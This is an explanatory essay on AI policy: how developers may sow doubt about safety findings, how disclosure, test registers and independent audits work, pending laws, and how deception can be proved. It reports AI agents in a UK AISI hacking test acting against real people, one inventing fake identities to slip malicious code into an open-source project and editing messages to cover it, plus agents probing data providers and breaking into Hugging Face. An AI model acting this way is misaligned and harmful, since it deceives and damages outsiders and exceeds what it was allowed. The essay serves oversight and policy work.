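A company may delay a rule for a few months by questioning one study, but it can gain much more time by demanding stronger evidence before any rule is adopted. Casper and colleagues argue that this is a danger in AI policy. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced models, objected that there was little scientific evidence for the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that a regulator that has to wait for it will never get it without the power to look inside the companies.

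They compare such arguments with a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three unattributed quotations and ask the reader to guess which came from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. It is hard to tell, but a sincere sceptic would write the same sentences, so a regulator can't identify dishonest doubt by its wording. The historical cases are also weak evidence because the danger turned out to be real in all four, while cases in which an industry asked for more evidence and the danger turned out to be small are easily forgotten.

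Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. It calls for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues find its proposed next steps too vague to act on. They also object that the article did not disclose the company ties of five of its authors, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties don't show that the argument was insincere or wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating supporters of evidence-based policy as a single bloc, and they thank two of the article's authors for discussions.

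The disagreement is partly about which kinds of rule need evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model is a substantive rule, while a duty to register the model, assess its risks or report incidents is a process rule. They concede that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But it is a bad reason to postpone a reporting duty, because the duty would produce the missing evidence. They describe the burden of extra paperwork as negligible compared with the risks, which may be right for registration but is less obvious for the independent assessments they also want.

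The two sides' positions may be close. In 2025, *Science* published a successor to the article, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Its 20 authors are the original 17 and three people who had led or written the California report. That report counts forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, on the ground that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. It also recommends "evidence-generating" policies such as incident reporting and access for outside researchers, which resemble Casper and colleagues' process rules. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both the *Science* article and Casper and colleagues' critique of the first version.

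When a developer says that the evidence for a risk is too weak, a regulator can check whether the developer supports giving outsiders the access they would need to study that risk. Its request for more evidence is at least consistent if it does, but a developer that opposes this access is helping to prevent outsiders from collecting the evidence it asks for.

### What the news coverage shows

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news reports for signs of industry influence. Regulatory capture means, roughly, that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss such reports. The team used these discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals to list 27 mechanisms of capture.

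Only some of the 27 tactics could sow doubt about a finding. These include downplaying harms, promoting studies that lack scientific rigour, funding research, and campaigning publicly against a particular person or topic. Others, such as political donations and moving work to countries with weaker rules, have little to do with evidence.

The team then applied the list to 100 articles: 25 drawn at random from a collection the experts had made, and 75 Reuters articles selected from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped partly on 44 and had nothing in common on 35, so careful readers evidently differ a lot over what counts as capture, at least before they discuss it. The two then discussed their disagreements and dropped any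 label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3% of those from Reuters.

The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16%) and that it creates red tape (15%). Both object to the burden of regulation, and a company can make them while accepting everything outsiders have found about its models. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI developers are running a campaign like the tobacco industry's. The study could also have missed such a campaign, because articles about summits and legislation would rarely cover a dispute over one safety test.

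Developers would have the means to run such a campaign. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found company representatives supplied 67% of the quotations in the *New York Times*' AI coverage, while civil society groups supplied 6%. They also cite Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) on how AI companies skew what scientists find, for instance by publishing internal research selectively, obstructing independent studies and choosing their collaborators.

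### The UK findings of August 2026

In August 2026, two developers objected to an outsider's finding within hours or days of its publication. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. It had given seven models a hacking exercise between 25 and 28 July, and some agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

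In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly pointed this out, the agent edited its earlier messages and considered starting again under another name. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), *Incident Report*, says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

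Anthropic replied that the instructions had set no specific limits on how the agents could use the internet, and that the conditions were "not representative of any of our production models", as Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests* reported. OpenAI wrote that the tests used "reduced-safeguard configurations that did not reflect ordinary deployment".

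These objections were accurate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the conditions as "deliberately permissive", because the institute had given the agents open internet access and had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI also pointed out that AISI had named the unclear instructions as a possible cause. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

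An objection can be accurate and still dishonest, since the propagandist in the simulation also tells no lies. What the company wants the regulator to conclude matters more. The difference in conditions is a good reason not to assume that a customer's copy of Claude would attack strangers, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the attacks happened, which neither company denied. Anthropic confirmed that its own agent had created the fake identities and said it was investigating, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. A company trying to sow doubt would be unlikely to volunteer this, since AISI had not attributed the identities to either company.

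The objection would mislead if a developer used it to suggest that the finding didn't matter in practice. Models can also attack real systems outside ordinary public use, as agents from an internal OpenAI model did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's dangers, said that Claude had apparently known in the UK tests that it was targeting a real person, which he took as a sign that Anthropic understood its models less well than it thought. If Anthropic found the same behaviour with its normal safeguards on and still blamed the test conditions, it would be sowing doubt. Nothing made public so far suggests that it has done this.

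The two companies also emphasized different things about the instructions. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI said its agents had used the internet in ways the instructions forbade, whereas Anthropic stressed the lack of specific restrictions. Both descriptions can be right if the instructions told the agents to stay inside the simulated network but did not say what they could do online. A regulator could check this in a few minutes by reading the instructions.

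A developer could still use repeat tests to cast doubt on the finding. If several outside groups each tried only ten runs, some would probably see no unsanctioned actions by chance, and the developer could publicise only those groups' results.

### Developers who warn about their own products

A strong objection to the comparison with tobacco is that cigarette makers hid their own evidence of danger, while many AI developers publish theirs. Bommasani and colleagues give several examples from 2025. Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, which it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training build weapons of mass destruction. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. It would be odd for a company to publish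 such things if its main aim were to convince regulators that AI is harmless.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch calls this emphasis on danger a different strategy. Warning of a future catastrophe can help a company by advertising how powerful its product is, and it may draw attention away from more ordinary harms that the product is already causing. Birhane and colleagues include both hyping a technology and minimising its harms in their list, and a company could do both at once. But a sincere warning can also be useful to the company, so its usefulness is poor evidence of deceit. A general warning also doesn't show that the company is honest about a particular finding. A developer that talks openly about the risk of AI-designed weapons may still dispute a report that its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

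Some outside tests also deserve the criticism they get. Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc". Casper and colleagues cite a review that found that many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. The Government Accountability Office accepted one of Anthropic's objections to its own chatbot tests. A regulator that dismissed every objection as an attempt to sow doubt would rely on bad tests and discourage developers from pointing out the faults.

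### Telling honest doubt from dishonest doubt

An honest critic can usually say what evidence would change their mind. If a developer thinks unclear instructions caused the behaviour AISI saw, AISI can repeat the exercise with clear ones. If the agents attack real people again, the developer should accept the finding or explain what else is wrong with the test. One new objection may be fair, because a second test can have its own faults. But if a developer responds to every test with a new objection it hadn't mentioned beforehand, the regulator should suspect that no result would satisfy the developer.

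The regulator can also check whether the developer judges favourable and unfavourable findings by the same standard. If a company dismisses an outsider's 122 runs as too few but publishes ten of its own as proof of safety, it doesn't believe that 122 is too few. Nor is its objection to a tester's funding sincere if it pays for its own favourable studies. To guard against selective reporting, the regulator can ask for a list of every study the company ran or funded on the question, including abandoned ones, and the number of trials in each.

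It also matters whether the company helps resolve the doubt it has raised. Anthropic said it would examine the records of its agents' reasoning. If it publishes what it finds, or lets AISI see the records, the objection will have led to better evidence. If it keeps the records to itself and continues to say the cause is unclear, it is partly responsible for the uncertainty.

An honest company can fail all of these tests because its lawyers forbid it to concede anything or because it withholds records to protect its security, while a careful deceiver can pass them, at least for a while. The two differ in whether they believe their own objections. In the oil industry, for example, researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980, the American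 Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change, six months after its own task force had heard that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

Without internal records like these, a regulator can rarely show that a developer is lying about its doubts. But the regulator can still order another test or act on the evidence it has, because neither requires proving what the developer believes.

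## Can independent testers and auditors stop a developer from exploiting trust?

A regulator that distrusts a developer's objections to a published finding can order another test. But if the developer is exploiting trust, there may be no published finding, so the regulator first needs someone outside the company who can get the information. Independent information providers (testers, auditors and researchers who don't rely on the developer's word) can tell the regulator that a test took place and make its result harder to fake. Disclosure theory, a branch of economics, explains why both matter.

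### What a regulator can learn from silence

Suppose every developer has to run the same test, which gives each model a risk score from 0 to 100. Developers can choose whether to publish their scores but can't fake them, and the scores are spread evenly over the range. If nobody published, the regulator would assume that each model had the average score of 50. Every developer with a lower score could then look safer by publishing. That would leave only scores above 50 unpublished, with an average of 75, so developers with scores between 50 and 75 would publish too. This continues until only the developers with the worst scores stay silent, and the regulator can infer that any unpublished score is close to 100. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

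The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know whether a developer has a result. Another economist, Ronald Dye, showed in 1985 that a company can then hide bad news, because outsiders can't tell whether the company is withholding news or has none.

Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, that the test always gives the right answer, and that developers publish only good results. If they test half of the models, chosen at random, they will find 350 safe ones and publish those results. The regulator hears nothing about the other 650 models. Of these, 150 failed the test and 500 were never tested, and 150 of the untested models are also dangerous. So 300 of the 650 models, or 46%, are dangerous.

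More generally, let *q* be the probability that a developer has tested its model. A developer stays silent if it ran no test (probability 1 − *q*) or ran one and got a bad result (probability 0.3*q*), so the total probability of silence is 1 − 0.7*q*. All the dangerous models belong to silent developers, so the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous is 0.3/(1 − 0.7*q*). This chance rises from 46% at *q* = 0.5 to 81% at *q* = 0.9, and to 100% if every developer has run the test.

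A developer with a bad result therefore benefits from doubt about whether it ran the test. If the regulator intervenes only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it will leave every silent developer alone while *q* is below about 0.57. At *q* = 0.9, it would intervene against all of them, including the developers of the 70 safe, untested models. Real developers may also withhold a good result because the details would help attackers, so silence is weaker evidence of danger than in this example.

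### What a register of tests would add

The regulator could require developers to enter each test in a public register before starting it. If developers tested half the models, the regulator could then divide the 650 models with no published result into two groups. All 150 models with a registered test would be dangerous. Of the 500 without one, 30% would be dangerous, the same share as before any testing.

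That 30% figure depends on developers choosing at random which models to test. If developers skip the test when they suspect a bad result, the untested models will be more dangerous than average. A developer could also run the test privately and register it only if the model passed. A register therefore works best alongside a duty to run certain tests and some way of detecting unregistered ones.

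Registering tests can't help if developers falsify the results. Suppose that developers test and register all 1,000 models, 300 of which are dangerous, but report good results for half of the dangerous ones. The regulator would see 850 good results, of which 150, or 18%, were false. If developers lied about every dangerous model, a model with a good result would still have a 30% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator would learn nothing from the test. Honest developers would also be hurt, because they could no longer prove that their models are safe. To prevent falsification, someone other than the developer has to run the test or check the raw records.

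### Who could check

Several kinds of outsider already do some of this work, with different access and different sources of money.

| Provider | What it can usually see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Models that developers agree to share, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off | Taxpayers |
| Contracted evaluator | The versions and documents that the developer selects | The developer or grant-makers |
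| Auditor | Internal records, staff and several models, depending on the depth of the audit | Often the audited company |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Work in progress, within agreed limits | Depends on the arrangement |
| Outside researcher | Public products and the traces that models leave on the internet | Grant-makers or the researcher's employer |

*Frontier AI Auditing* found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and system cards sometimes didn't name them, so nobody else could ask them what they had been unable to check. A few government institutes had tried working with deeper access, including to a model's written reasoning and the company's internal documents.

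Outside researchers can work with less permission from the company, though they also see less of it. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory that found AI agents probing public data providers for security weaknesses as early as March 2026. The agents had ordinary data-retrieval tasks and started probing when normal retrieval failed, much as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare case. Outside researchers also exposed the episode in which OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites.

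Even so, Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents of July 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is less true of the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim announced first. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI said so, and a researcher who finds such traces may have the same difficulty. (Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI developers, so he has a stake in the remedy he recommends.)

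### Four levels of assurance

An outsider with access to the company can miss a lot too, and readers of the outsider's report need to know how much it may have missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI models. The paper defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims and of how the developer behaves, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

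| Level | Duration and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
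| 2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and to internal messages about safety | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
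| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. They can run their own tests, but if the company shows them a weaker model than the one its staff use, they probably won't notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

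At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models to confirm that the models are the same. This comparison would have helped settle the dispute over which model Google tested before it updated Deep Think. But the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they examined are typical of the rest.

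Auditors make no such assumption at levels 3 and 4. One of their tools is compute accounting, or tracking what a company does with its computing power. If a developer's chips were busy all month but its records account for only 80% of the work, the auditors can ask about the other 20%. This is better at revealing hidden models than hidden tests, because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, while running 100 network exercises takes very little. Auditors would depend more on logs, messages and interviews to find a hidden test.

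*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It warns that neither level is likely to detect fraud. Levels 3 and 4, which are designed to detect it, didn't exist when the paper came out in January 2026. It suggested that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. So outsiders can already catch careless developers and some dishonest ones, but nobody can yet offer regulators an audit that would rule out determined deception.

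Developing the technology, finding qualified people, and persuading companies to open their files are harder problems than cost. The cost estimates are very rough, but even several million dollars a year is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training one model.

### Catching the invented developer

Suppose auditors carry out a level 2 audit of the invented developer, which reported that its model had solved 12 exercises but left out the second run, in which the model solved 41. The company has 1,000 test transcripts, 20 of which come from the second run. If the auditors read 50 random transcripts, they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 and learning of the second run. But only one transcript shows the contact with the real server, and they have a 5% chance of reading it. They would have to read 950 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

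Sampling is therefore much better at revealing a widespread practice than a single incident. Software can help, as it did when Anthropic scanned 481 million of its own transcripts. An auditor could run its own scan of the whole archive, but it would still have to decide what to search for and which flagged transcripts to read.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors choose the sample and that the archive is complete. If the company chooses the 50 transcripts, or has already deleted the one about the server, the chance of finding it is zero. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. A log that nobody can alter unnoticed would stop a company from secretly deleting or editing records before the auditors arrive, but staff could still run a test on a machine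 that keeps no log.

An audit can also be right about everything it covers and still mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and gives four ways it can happen:

- The auditors examine the company's best-behaved model and miss a more dangerous one that only its staff use.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- The model and its safeguards pass their tests separately but fail when the company combines them.
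- The auditors check the security of the public product while thieves could steal the model itself from a less secure internal system.

All four can happen by accident, but a developer could also cause the first deliberately by steering auditors to its public chatbot. It could then truthfully tell the regulator that it had passed an independent audit. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine the whole company and that their conclusions lapse automatically when the company makes an important change.

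### Laws and pledges that would put auditors in place

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards for frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law, SB 315, doesn't require the audits until 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating it, which may have made it more lenient, more workable, or both. How much the audits reveal will depend largely on which records the auditors can see.

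As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 53, which California did pass, has no mechanism for independent verification.

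The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continuously assess whether the company was reducing catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, and could demand unredacted records at any time.

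This is close to the access auditors would have at level 3. The bill also prohibits material misrepresentations in any report or opinion, and developers that broke its verification rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. A verifier that discovered the invented developer had hidden the 41 wouldn't face this deadline unless it also found an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems earlier.

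As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for independent audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, expand independent verification, and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic House leader, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill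 Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

Voluntary promises have moved faster. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. The accord isn't legally enforceable. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

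Embedded evaluators could see tests as staff ran them, which would make it harder for a developer to leave a test out of a report. METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI showed how much a short visit can reveal, though that visit came after the attack on Hugging Face and had a specific incident to investigate. Embedded evaluators would need permission to tell the regulator what they saw. A company can also withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause development.

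### Who pays the auditor

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes California congressman Sam Liccardo, who names third-party auditing among the ideas that both large AI developers and safety advocates support. The two groups may have different kinds of auditors in mind, and the difference matters because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it with a more lenient one.

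*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that having companies pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for another contract. The paper therefore recommends that audit firms disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. It also recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for the easiest terms. At level 3, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

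Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to stay under 15%. There may not be seven suitable developers, though the auditor could also work for smaller AI companies. Many of the people who best understand these models own shares in the companies that make them, so excluding them all could leave too few experts.

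Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would "retain" its verifier, which suggests that the developer would choose and pay the verifier. Fathom would address this conflict of interest by creating a market of competing verifiers, whose licences the government could revoke if their work proved poor. That would deter a verifier from approving an obviously dangerous model. It would do less to stop a verifier from overlooking something that nobody else was likely to find, as is usual when a company exploits trust. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

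A regulator could instead assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a fund that all developers pay into. Auditors would then lose nothing by reporting bad news, but the regulator would need to know enough to choose good ones. Government funding isn't a complete solution either, since a government institute may still need the company's cooperation to see an unreleased model.

### Access on the developer's terms

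Developers restrict access partly to protect their secrets, but companies in other industries let outsiders inspect confidential information without taking it away. When one company considers buying another, a small team may study the confidential files in a closed-off "clean room". AI auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, with penalties for leaks.

The developer also shouldn't be able to see the auditor's tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

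If a company still refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. By the logic of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, once everybody knows that the auditor asked for a record and that the company has it, refusing to hand it over suggests that it contains bad news. The auditor can't draw that inference about a record it has never heard of, and may need a tip from an employee to learn that the record exists.

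### Shared blind spots and false assurance

Even honest auditors with full access can all miss the same problem. Suppose again that 30% of models are dangerous, and that an auditor misses the danger in half of them. Out of 100 models, the auditor will clear 70 safe ones and 15 dangerous ones, so about 18% of the cleared models will be dangerous. If a second auditor also misses half, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first auditor's, only about 10% of the models cleared by both will be dangerous. If the second auditor uses the same methods and misses the same models, the figure stays at 18%, even though the regulator has paid for a second audit.

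AI auditors are likely to share some blind spots, because few people do this work and many of them use similar tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends a larger and more varied pool of auditors and, at level 4, several teams that are independent of each other. A developer that knew which methods its auditors shared could also hide a problem where none of them would look.

Some critics, including campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI, think that outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a test protects nobody unless someone has to act on the result, and they know of no outside evaluation that has forced a developer to delay or withdraw a model. In their view, evaluations also take up money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for stricter laws. They also object that evaluators accept a system in which the public has to show that a model is dangerous,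 when the company should have to show that it is safe.

Defenders reply that evaluators helped bring about the laws on advanced AI that the European Union, California and New York already have. A legislature can also require audits more easily if competent auditors already exist. This is a reasonable defence of building up the profession, and the Illinois law gives it some support. But requiring an audit does not oblige anyone to act on the findings, so the critics' main point still applies where the law requires only an audit.

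A developer gains by hiding a bad result if it may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe before release removes that gain, because the regulator then treats a silent developer in the same way as one that has failed the test. In the example with 1,000 models, all 650 silent cases would stay off the market. These include 350 safe models that nobody had tested, and their developers would then have a strong reason to test them. The rule would also give developers a stronger motive to falsify results, so independent testing would become more important. Defenders of evaluations doubt that such a rule is politically achievable soon, and they point out that American drug law also became strict in stages.

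Finally, critics argue that evaluators aren't independent. Many of their staff have worked for the leading developers, and evaluators must stay on good terms with those developers to keep their access. METR's chief executive has acknowledged that in some of its early work, confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to alert anyone to worrying findings. Defenders answer that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also hire from banks, and that a person's former employer is poor evidence of what they would conceal. They are probably right about past employment, but relying on developers for access is a more serious problem. If an evaluator finds something worrying and can't report it, its involvement may still reassure the regulator.

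An auditor can reduce this false assurance by stating in its report how deep the audit went and what it had to take on trust, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. A developer would find it harder to present three weeks of testing as proof of honesty if the auditors wrote on the report's first page that they could not have detected intentional concealment.

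## How can deception be proved, and what does proof change?

An auditor can discover that a developer's report was wrong without discovering whether anyone lied. Often the regulator doesn't need to know, because it can order a new test or a corrected report either way. But when a developer disputes an outsider's finding, the regulator has to decide whom to believe, and proof that the developer has been lying can decide the question.

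### What a counter-study is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. The regulator then reads an outside study with a result that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds of danger rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The developer replies with an equally strong study suggesting the model is safe, and the probability falls back to 50%.

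Later, the regulator learns that the developer would have published a reassuring study whether or not the model was safe. The developer may have faked the result, or it may have run several honest studies and published only the one it liked. In both cases, the regulator would have read the same reassurance if the model were dangerous, so the counter-study is no evidence of safety, and the probability of danger returns to 80%.

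The regulator doesn't have to be certain of this. Suppose an honest study would be reassuring 80% of the time for a safe model and 20% of the time for a dangerous one, while a deceiver's study is always reassuring. A regulator that thinks the developer is equally likely to be honest or a deceiver should expect reassurance 90% of the time for a safe model and 60% of the time for a dangerous one. The counter-study is then only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so the probability of danger is about 73%, which is about three quarters of the way from 50% to 80%.

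Proof of this kind has less effect if no outsider has studied the model, as is usual when a company exploits trust. A regulator that starts with a 50% estimate that the model is dangerous, and reads only the developer's reassuring study, will lower its estimate to 20%. If it then learns that the developer always publishes reassuring results, it will go back to 50%, knowing no more about the model than it did at the start.

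A regulator would learn more if the proof of deception included a hidden test result. Suppose investigators find an unpublished internal study that also points to danger, and that is independent of the outside study and equally strong. The probability of danger would then rise to 94%, or to 80% if there had been no outside study.

The regulator also has to decide which of the developer's other results to doubt. If the executive who signs every safety report arranged the deception about the network tests, the regulator has good reason to discount the biology tests too. If one manager arranged it to protect his own project, the biology tests may be sound. A regulator that ignored them anyway would know less about the model, and the developer would have less reason to test honestly because nobody would believe a good result.

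### What the regulator has to show

To show that a false report was a deception, the regulator needs evidence of what the company knew and when, and of what it told others. It also needs evidence that the people responsible knew about the discrepancy. Suppose the invented developer's logs show that the model solved 41 exercises in the second run, on 3 March. On 20 March, the company tells the regulator that 12 is the most the model can solve. The log and the report together prove that the report was false, but not that the executive who signed it was lying, because he may never have heard of the second run. A message from 10 March in which he asked staff to leave that run out would be much better evidence that he lied.

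The strength of evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do with that evidence. A regulator deciding only how much weight to give a study can act on a half-belief, as in the example. In most American civil cases, the side making a claim must show that its claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator may therefore be right to distrust a developer that it could never successfully prosecute.

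When a company's statements conflict, courts sometimes infer that it knew some were false. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. The public got the full account only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and the court compared the regulatory record with the public statements. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that the court found the gaps were enough to support allegations that the public statements were false and that Cruise knew it. The court allowed key parts of the lawsuit to continue but did not find that Cruise had lied.

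The same ruling suggests that precise claims are easier to disprove. Cruise had described its cars both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4" autonomy. The court let investors challenge the "Level 4" claim because a published engineering standard defines the term. It rejected their challenge to "fully driverless" because it thought investors would take the phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Similarly, a regulator can more easily check an AI developer's reported score on a named test than its claim that its safeguards are "robust".

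### How the tobacco papers came out

The best-known proof that an industry was sowing doubt comes from the tobacco companies' own files. In April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. A paralegal had secretly copied thousands of pages while working for a law firm that represented the company. In a 1963 document, the company's top lawyer had written that it was in the business of selling "an addictive drug".

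In 1998, tobacco companies settled lawsuits by American states and agreed to make millions more pages public. In 2006, a federal judge relied heavily on internal documents when she ruled that the major companies had spent decades defrauding the public about smoking. Doctors already knew that cigarettes were dangerous, but the documents showed that the companies had privately accepted much of what they disputed in public. This made it hard to treat their position as honest scientific disagreement.

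But a memo from 1963 couldn't prove that Brown & Williamson's chief executive in 1994 was lying. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, said he had heard the chief executive privately describe the business as delivering nicotine. The company disputed Wigand's account and sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Prosecutors investigated the tobacco executives for perjury but never charged any of them.

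### Where the evidence about an AI developer could come from

AI developers probably have more complete records than the tobacco companies had, since they can automatically log everything a model does and their staff discuss the results in electronic messages. But developers can delete those records, so a regulator that suspects deception should order the company to preserve them before asking detailed questions.

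Some agencies can demand documents from companies without alleging a violation. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, lets the commission order companies to provide detailed information about their business practices. According to Pao and colleagues, the commission used this power in September 2025 to ask companies that offer companion chatbots what they had told users and parents about negative effects. This power is useful when a regulator can't yet show that a company has lied, because the evidence is in the company's files.

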